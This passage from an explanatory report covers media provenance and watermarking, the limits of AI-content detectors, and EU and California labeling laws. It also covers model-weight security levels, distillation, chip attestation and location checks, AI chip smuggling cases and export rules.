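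PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. The cryptography worked, since a real Nikon key had signed exactly that image and the checking software correctly reported this. The camera had failed before the signing, by treating an image from elsewhere as one of its own photographs.

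Nikon paused the service, which stopped owners from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing images. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revocation protects people only if their software checks whether a certificate has been revoked, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking websites still accepted the false images. Revoking every certificate also hurts honest photographers, because their genuine pictures carried the same kind of signature as the pug image.

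### Embedding and reading a watermark

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when somebody copies a file without its record. In a simple watermark for a gray picture, where each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, a secret key randomly assigns every pixel a plus or a minus. The generator then makes the plus pixels brighter by 1 and the minus pixels darker by 1, which is too small a change for anyone to see.

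To read the watermark, software with the key subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness. It keeps that number for plus pixels, reverses its sign for minus pixels, and averages the results. The average is close to 0 in an unmarked picture, because the key is unrelated to the image, and close to 1 in a marked picture, because the watermark adds 1 to each pixel's result.

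The result is reliable because there are so many pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50, chance moves the average of a million pixels by only about 0.05 (50 divided by the square root of a million). The software might report a watermark whenever the average is above 0.25, five times that amount. About one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures would pass that threshold.

Cropping the picture to a tenth of its size leaves 100,000 pixels. Chance then moves the average by about 0.16, so the threshold has to rise to about 0.79 to keep false alarms as rare as before. The watermark still passes about nine times in ten, provided the software can work out which part of the pattern remains. If only a hundredth of the picture is left, the watermark almost never passes.

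Current systems use two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, one to embed the mark and one to read it. During training, developers crop, compress and recolor the marked pictures before passing them to the second network, so that the networks learn marks that survive such changes. For audio, the first network embeds the mark by making small changes to the sound.

Published tests suggest that good image watermarks survive a lot of ordinary editing. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) identified over 90 percent of generated images after cropping them to 10 percent of their content, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. Audio watermarks have done less well. In *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine systems against 22 kinds of distortion and deliberate attack, and none survived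 them all.

Deliberate removal is a harder test for a watermark than editing. The winners of a removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 erased 95.7 percent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. This suggests that watermarks are unreliable against determined forgers, but most people who share a synthetic picture don't try to remove its watermark.

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for the state legislature, is more pessimistic about watermarks, even in ordinary use. It describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and says that common screenshot tools, file compression and image editors strip watermarks fairly easily. It cites no tests for this claim, which is too sweeping if the image results are typical of the best systems. The claim is fair for weaker watermarks and for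 signed records, which screenshots never preserve.

The committee also warns that people can get a generator's watermark added to a real photograph, which then appears synthetic. This is more troubling than its other warning because it affects genuine pictures. The public also has to rely on the generator's maker to check for a watermark, since the check usually requires the secret key, whereas anyone can check a signed record.

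Watermarks also work only for content from generators that add them. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its SynthID system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, but that figure doesn't show whether images made with other developers' models are marked. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can usually turn watermarking off.

### Why most of a detector's flags can be wrong

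A detector needs no cooperation from anyone, which is its great attraction. Its weakness is partly arithmetic. Suppose that 1 percent of the items on a platform are fake, and that a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine items. Out of 10,000 items:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake items | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 genuine items | 495 | 9,405 |

The detector flags 590 items, of which only 95, or about 16 percent, are fake. Removing every flagged item would remove about five genuine ones for each fake. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand genuine items.

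The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips. If half of those are fake, 95 percent of its flags are correct. Companies that sell detectors often test them on roughly equal numbers of fake and genuine items, so an advertised accuracy of 95 percent can be true and still mislead a platform about how many flags will be correct.

Real detectors have also been less accurate than this one outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered online in 2024. On a common measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but none matched trained forensic analysts. The best was right about 78 percent of the time on video and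 89 percent on audio. If a detector is right 78 percent of the time on both fake and genuine items, and 1 percent of items are fake, only about 3.5 percent of the items it flags are fake.

Companies have since updated both generators and detectors, so those percentages are out of date. The drop will probably persist, because detectors are trained on existing fakes and then have to judge newer ones. Many people now ask a chatbot instead, which seems to be worse. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, showed three leading chatbots 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, without their visible watermarks. The chatbots failed to recognize the videos as AI-generated 78 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the chatbot. Twenty videos is a small sample, and these chatbots were not built as detectors, but the failure rates are too high to be explained by chance.

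### Whether proving authenticity works better

Viewers can verify a digital signature, but they can't confirm that a picture is authentic by looking at it. Many supporters of provenance therefore want honest publishers to prove that their pictures are authentic, so that viewers can ignore pictures without such proof. This plan can work only if most genuine media carries a record of its origin, the record reaches viewers, the signing keys are trustworthy, and viewers look at the record and understand it.

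Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach a record to every photograph, and several makers of professional cameras offer signing. But people keep phones and cameras for years, so older models will continue to produce unsigned pictures.

Provenance records often fail to reach the viewer. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora that carried Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms in October. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to find it. One video is weak evidence, but Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, ran a larger audit that autumn with similar results. It put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled only about 30 percent. Both tests used synthetic media,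 but a platform that discards a generator's record will probably discard a photographer's too. Some platforms had publicly promised to label such posts, so ignorance of the standard probably doesn't explain the failure.

A watermark can partly solve this problem. It has room for a short code that points to a copy of the record in an online database, so software can find the record after a platform has stripped it. This works only if somebody keeps the database running and the viewer's software checks it.

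Wider adoption makes signing keys harder to protect, because each additional phone or camera model that can sign could have a fault like the one in Nikon's camera. One faulty model does not discredit every signer.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a simulated social media feed, with and without provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, as intended. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest pictures as well. The participants also had the information in front of them, whereas people on a real platform may have to tap an icon they don't recognize.

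Weaknesses at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of genuine videos carry a record, platforms preserve half of those records, and one viewer in five checks the record when there is one. Then viewers check a record in only 5 percent of viewings of genuine videos. Doubling the number of cameras that sign their videos would raise that to 10 percent.

The argument for proving authenticity is much stronger away from public feeds. A newspaper's picture editor can receive the original file directly from a photographer, with the record of its origin intact, and has a professional reason to check it. The same is true of a court, or of an insurer that asks customers to photograph damage with its own app. In these cases a few organizations can agree on a procedure, and nobody has to persuade millions of viewers to change their habits. Proving authenticity can succeed in these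 settings now, but it will probably take many years to work for videos that strangers forward to one another.

Even then, a record attached to a file doesn't show who is on a live call. The California committee reports that a multinational company in Hong Kong lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video conference in which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was fake. The employee could have checked by calling the real officer on a known number, which would have cost less than any of these technologies.

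### Doubt about genuine footage

Ignoring everything without a signed record would be dangerous while genuine media often lack one. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 items are fake, and that no fake has a valid record. If 10 percent of the genuine items have one, the other 8,910 do not, so only about 1.1 percent of the items without a valid record are fake, barely more than the 1 percent among all items.

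| Genuine items with a record | Genuine items without one | Chance that an item without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 990 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 50.3% |

Even if 90 percent of genuine items were signed, far more than today, someone who dismissed everything unsigned would still reject about ten genuine items for each fake. A missing record becomes a good reason for suspicion only when almost every genuine item has one.

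The genuine items without records would come disproportionately from people with old or cheap phones, and from witnesses who removed identifying information because they were afraid. Secret recordings would be especially hard to check. Days before Slovakia's election in 2023, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. He lost, though nobody knows whether the recording was the reason. A real leaked recording of the same conversation would also have lacked a signature, and listeners would not have expected one, so its absence would not have helped them identify the fake.

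Guilty people can exploit this uncertainty. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph taken at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and other photographers had pictures of the same crowd. A similar claim about a lone witness's only clip would have been harder to refute.

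How much the tactic achieves is uncertain. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a true scandal misinformation won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but mostly failed to among people who had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a realistic video by typing a sentence, so people may find it easier to doubt a video now.

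Labels on synthetic media could increase doubt or create misplaced trust. The legislator who introduced California's latest labeling bill, quoted in the committee's analysis, warns that visible labels imply to viewers that everything unlabeled is authentic. A fake from a generator that adds no label would then look more convincing than if nothing were labeled.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California have both made some of these defenses compulsory. These are the main dates, as the rules stand in December 2026:

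| Duty applies from | Place | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Makers of new AI systems | Mark generated content so that software can recognize it |
| August 2, 2026 | EU | Organizations that use AI systems | Label deepfakes and some AI-generated text |
| August 2, 2026 | California | Makers of generators with over a million monthly users | Embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free checking tool |
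| September 30, 2026 | California | Makers of all publicly accessible generators | The same duties, in revised form |
| December 2, 2026 | EU | Makers of AI systems on the market before August 2 | Mark generated content |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Large platforms | Detect, show and preserve provenance records |
| January 1, 2027 | California | Sites that host generators for download | Not knowingly offer a generator that adds no disclosure |
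| January 1, 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Attach provenance information by default |

The European duties come from the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), text needs a label only if it concerns matters of public interest and no person has reviewed it or taken editorial responsibility for it. Routine help with spelling and grammar is exempt. An amending law that took effect on July 27 set the later date for older systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Content already circulating before August 2 needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt.

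In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code that gives companies one way to show that they comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that companies following the code should generally use several layers of marking, and that fines for not marking content can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Layers make sense given the tests, because a signed record is hard to forge but easy to lose, while a watermark survives editing better but carries less information.

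As the committee summarizes it, California's original plan was to label synthetic content "fake", label much real content "real", and display both labels prominently online. The first part has changed the most. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 1000, the law of September 30, which extended the duties to generators of any size and dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The hidden disclosure must give the maker's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. It must also be "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Published evidence suggests that few audio watermarks would meet that standard.

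SB 1000 also fixed a mismatch between generators and platforms. Under the earlier rules, a generator could have used a private kind of mark, while platforms had to look only for marks that follow a widely adopted standard, so users might never have learned about the disclosure. The new law requires disclosures that comply with such standards or work alongside them.

The other two parts come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025). From January, it applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These must tell users whether a file has provenance data, let them inspect it and, where technically feasible, not knowingly strip it. This addresses the failure that The Washington Post and Indicator found. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation, so a platform that ignored a single duty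 for a year would owe about $1.8 million. A large platform could easily afford that, but the total could be much higher if a court counted each stripped file as a violation.

Unfortunately, platforms have to display records a year before camera makers have to create them, and the rule for cameras covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028 onward. For some years, Californians will therefore see records much more often on synthetic media than on genuine photographs.

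The rule will also be hard to enforce against open-weight models. A site that hosts a generator breaks the rule only if it knows that the generator adds no disclosure, and the rule does not apply to people who have already downloaded one. If a company licenses a generator and changes it so that it no longer complies, the maker has 72 hours to withdraw the license or send a warning, but the maker has no duty to look for such changes. These laws will probably work for large companies that already want to comply, but much less well against people who intend to deceive.

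Labels can also mislead when everyone is honest. Some people with conditions such as ALS, which can take away the ability to speak, use AI voices to say their own words. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, objected that a label would present such speech as synthetic and might reveal the speaker's disability. Until January 1, 2029, SB 1000 exempts generators designed mainly as assistive technology. After that, their hidden disclosures must identify them as assistive technology.

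Some of the worst harm from synthetic media doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school, and labeling the images "AI-generated" would have done little to help the students. Websites that make such images received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that such abuse is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. In its July amendments, the EU turned from labels to a ban on using AI to make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent.

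## Protecting AI chips and model weights

A digital signature can prove that a photograph came from a particular camera, and a similar one can prove that a program is running on a particular chip. Such proofs could help with both tasks of compute security: stopping thieves from copying a model's weights, and keeping advanced AI chips away from companies and governments that the law bars from having them or renting them over the internet.

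Protecting chips and protecting model weights are connected because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100 AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold the whole model, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each are enough. Export controls will therefore rarely stop a thief from running one copy, but they can limit how many copies the thief runs and whether the thief can train a better model.

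### Why weight theft is different

A stolen copy of an AI model keeps working even if the developer withdraws the model from its own service. After most other break-ins, the victim can undo some of the damage, as when a hospital resets its passwords or a bank cancels stolen card numbers.

Two early leaks show how hard it is to recall a model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Somebody posted them publicly about a week later, and copies kept circulating even after Meta asked websites to remove them. Mistral shared a model with customers for early testing, and an employee of one customer leaked it in January 2024. Both leaks came from people who had permission to use the weights, so neither required a break-in.

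Theft also removes the safeguards of the developer's service. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and use it without anyone watching for misuse or cutting off access. An open-weight release removes the same safeguards, but it gives the model to everyone rather than only to the thief. Much of the harm from theft would fall on people other than the developer, so the developer may spend too little on prevention.

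The size of model weights helps defenders because large files take longer to steal over a network. At a gigabit per second, two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to leave a data center. If the developer limits unexplained outgoing traffic to a megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 185 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. These limits don't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so the developer also has to control who enters the building.

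### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attacker that it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
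| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer has to defend against all of them, since one successful attack is enough to steal the weights. The report's attacker budgets also date from 2024. If AI agents make skilled attack work cheaper, as they did in the PaperCut campaign, a gang with $1 million may be able to do what once took $10 million, and a developer's security could drop a level even if its defenses stay the same.

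*Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that no developer publicly states which level it has reached, so outsiders can only estimate it. Anthropic came closest to stating its level in May 2025, when it strengthened protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. It said these should stop most thieves, including criminal groups, but did not claim they would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That seems to match SL3 without full protection from insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but it does not show which level the company has achieved. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, puts its fictional leading developer at SL2.

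SL2 or a partial SL3 is therefore a reasonable guess for 2025, but nobody outside the companies can check it. Developers have a fair reason for secrecy, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves. An outside auditor could still inspect the protections in private and publish only the security level.

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible and would probably require help from the government's national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He wants the country to have the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important, rather than to move every model there now.

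*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for data centers at this level, was first published only in 2026. It aims for protection that could "plausibly thwart" the top operations of the most capable states, so even SL5 would not guarantee security. There is no agreed completion date. A new chip usually takes two or three years to go from design to production, so a program that needed one and began now would finish around 2029. AI could shorten the design work but would do less to speed up construction and staff vetting.

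### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can also ask a model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it on their own models. The competitor does not need access to the weights, so even perfect data center security would not prevent it.

How much capability a model gains from training on another model's answers depends on what those answers contain. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but gained little factual accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning seems to transfer much better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model, and the mid-sized model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. A model of the same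 size that learned mainly by trial and error solved 47 percent, and R1 solved about 80 percent.

However, DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, while some developers hide or summarize their models' reasoning, partly to make copying harder. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its own experiment, but Anthropic did not show how much the exchanges had improved the companies' models.

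Developers can limit each account's use and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Checking customers, as DNA suppliers do, is useful because a single question from someone copying a model looks much like one from an ordinary user. A distilled model usually stays somewhat behind the original and still takes chips to train, so distillation makes chip controls more important to governments that want to keep a lead.

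Methods can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than two thousand pages about the company's AI technology. The limit on outgoing traffic would not have prevented this theft, because two thousand pages contain very little data.

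### What a chip can prove

Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to use it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and lets only an isolated part of the chip work on it, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. With remote attestation, the chip can also prove to somebody elsewhere which software it is running. Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a data center that belongs to another company:

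1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the data center.
2. A chip there loads the agreed software into its isolated area and computes a hash of it.
3. The chip signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The developer checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the hash.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights, in a form that only the isolated area can read.

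If a dishonest administrator changes the software, its hash will be different and the administrator will never receive the key. But the agreed software may have a flaw, and an insider at the developer may be able to approve a bad version. In either case the hash still matches, much as Nikon's camera put a genuine signature on a picture it had not taken.

Location checks use the same kind of key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal had to go there and back. All of China is more than 1,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply that fast to a landmark in Singapore proves that the chip is not in China. A slow reply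 proves very little, because network congestion could have delayed it.

| Check | What it proves | To whom | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip is running particular software | The owner of the weights or data | The manufacturer, the secrecy of the chip's key, and the software |
| Timed reply | The chip with a particular key is within a certain distance | Whoever runs the landmark | The secrecy of the key and the landmark's position and clock |
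| On-site audit | The inspector saw the equipment on that day | The government or the seller | The inspector's honesty and ability to spot a fake |
| Operator's certificate | The operator says that it still has the chips | The government | The operator |

Confidential computing does not appear in the table because it hides data and proves nothing without attestation.

All the cryptographic checks fail if someone extracts the key from a chip. In 2025, academic researchers published physical attacks that broke some of the protections in Intel and AMD processors, and one team showed that its attack also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise these products are secure against people who can tamper with the hardware.

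That limit matters less for weights than for smuggled chips. A developer can put guards and cameras around its own servers, and a cloud company that tampers with a customer's machines risks its business. A smuggler can work on the chip in private for as long as necessary. Manufacturers would need hardware that resists tampering by whoever holds it, which is much harder to build than hardware that resists a remote hacker.

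### How chips reach barred buyers

In the case with the most public detail, US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker sold servers to a Southeast Asian firm that secretly sent them on to China (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, March 2026). The firm bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

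According to the indictment, the group filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them, to fool the manufacturer's auditors and later the government's inspectors. A court has not yet ruled on these allegations, but the broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

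An inspector who counts servers is judging them by appearance. A dummy server has no working chip and cannot produce a cryptographic signature, so even a basic check for one would have exposed it, wherever the real servers were.

Other cases are at earlier stages. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes charges against the owner of a small technology company, who allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Officials suspect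 Megaspeed of smuggling some of the servers into China.

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that was detected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations and finds that, by the end of 2025, they had the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected cases, is 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

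Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's total computing power. Documented smuggling cases come to about a quarter of the number of chips China bought legally or produced itself, so that supply must be about 1.2 million chips. Smuggled chips would then make up between about 20 and 57 percent of the total, which is a large share even at the low end.

CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Both estimates extrapolate from known cases, so both could be wrong if those cases are unusual. Trade records are a partly independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently,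 but large-scale smuggling explains a $3.2 billion gap better than clerical error does.

These figures suggest that chip controls fail the second part of the working test. The rules exist, but enforcement has not covered enough of the trade. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, which have to pay smugglers extra and go without the manufacturer's support.

### The rules in December 2026

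A company that cannot buy chips can rent them remotely, and for years this was largely legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A US rule covering these rentals took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, issued the rule, but BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

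The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of speed that also accounts for numerical precision. That is about 760 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Data centers already serving such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

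A Chinese company can still rent fewer than 760 H100s in each of several unconnected data centers. That would be enough for many businesses and for research on smaller models, but training a leading model takes many thousands of closely connected chips. The threshold therefore fits the rule's stated purpose of undermining such companies' ability to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but it does less to limit other uses of rented chips.

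The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the end use, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully companies check their customers. A Chinese buyer can conceal its identity by using a company registered elsewhere, and no chip can detect who owns that company. Location checks would not help either, because they would correctly show that a rented chip is in Malaysia even while an engineer in Hangzhou uses it.

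The same rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies' data centers there are exempt if their owners file monthly reports. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. That eliminated the special export classification for model weights, so the United States has tightened its chip controls but no longer has an export rule written for weights.

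Export policy on China itself has both loosened and tightened. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. In May, the bureau confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

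No American law yet requires a way to verify where chips are. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, says it would require a way to verify an advanced chip's location before export. The requirement may be looser than that sounds, because the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept periodic audits or certificates from an American operator, as well as timed replies to a landmark server. Dummy servers might again fool an auditor who visits by appointment.

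The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version of the act. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding chip security to the annual defense bill, starting with a government assessment of which mechanisms work. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the defense bill would include the act. In early December, Congress was still deciding what the final defense bill would contain.

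### Disputes over location checks

A check that finds smuggled chips also reveals information about honest customers. A check that times a chip's reply reveals only the chip's rough distance from a landmark, and exporters already tell the government where they are sending chips. The check does not have to reveal what the chip is computing or for whom. The stronger worry is that a government could demand more information once the reporting system exists. Engineers can't rule that out, so customers would depend on legal limits on what the government may collect.

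Foreign governments may object to American reporting systems inside their data centers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. A program can report a chip's location without being able to turn the chip off. For a country such as Malaysia, checking location by timing a chip's reply may also be less intrusive than visits from American inspectors, and it could help the country argue that its data centers no longer need special licenses. A government that distrusts Washington would still have to trust the software unless outside experts could examine it.

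Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that developers have already demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration does not show how often the checks would fail across a million chips on ordinary networks. Occasional slow replies should matter little, because one fast reply is enough to pass the check. If congestion delays half of all replies at random, the chance that twenty in a row are late is about one in a million. But bad routing can delay every reply, so a landmark has to be reasonably close to the data center.

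Chips that never reply are harder to interpret. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a million chips have been exported and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, none of which reply. Of the chips still with honest owners, 3 percent don't reply either, because they are broken, switched off or on an isolated network. About 39,700 chips are then silent, and a quarter of those are smuggled. Treating every silent chip as smuggled would be unfair to most of the owners, but an inspector who visits silent chips would find a smuggled one about 25 times as often as one who picks chips at random. This strongly supports using the checks to direct inspections, but gives little support for automatic penalties.

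Chipmakers also fear losing sales if customers see American chips as tracking devices. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by 2027. If he is right, few buyers would switch to Huawei over a location check, though more might if Huawei catches up or if they care more about independence than speed. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that firms that track sensitive shipments have backed the bill, although they might well gain business from it. Nvidia has built optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location, so it mainly objects to a compulsory system.

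Any such law would come too late for chips that have already been smuggled. Honest owners of H100s could add a location check through a software update, but people with smuggled H100s have no reason to install it.

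## Giving defenders a head start

Location checks would be more useful if manufacturers had built them into AI chips before the smuggling began. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a strategy for influencing the order in which technologies arrive, called differential technology development. He argued that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology for good, but can often influence whether it arrives before or after the technologies that protect against it. They should therefore slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones.

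In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed this into a principle for governments and research funders. They count a technology as protective if it makes a risky technology safer, defends people against its misuse, or substitutes for something riskier. In the case of synthetic DNA, screening software inside a benchtop machine does the first, a vaccine does the second, and a method that lets scientists study a harmless fragment instead of a live virus does the third.

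In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin set out defensive acceleration, which emphasizes speeding up protection more than slowing anything down. He also worries about giving anyone the power to decide who may use AI, so he prefers defenses that work without a central authority, such as cleaner air and secure open-source software. In 2025, however, he suggested that, as a last resort, governments might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to slow AI development.

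### Three policies

People use these ideas to support three policies with different drawbacks. One is to build defensive tools first. The Course Correct gives the example of Rosalind Biodefense, an OpenAI program meant to speed up the development of biological defenses. This policy takes nothing away from anyone, and its main risk is that nobody adopts the tools.

Another policy is to give only a chosen group access to a capability that could help attackers or defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Honest people outside the group then have to do without it. Finally, someone who discovers a weakness can delay publication and tell only the people who can fix it. Microsoft's researchers did this when they found that redesigned proteins got past DNA screening software. Until publication, everyone else is exposed to a danger they don't know about, and outside experts can't check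 the claim.

It is consistent to support one of these policies and oppose another. Restriction and delay are useful only if they give defenders a head start, and the argument that they do has three premises:

1. Defenders get the capability before attackers do.
2. Defenders can turn it into working protection before attackers catch up.
3. The protection still works after attackers have caught up.

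### Who gets the capability first

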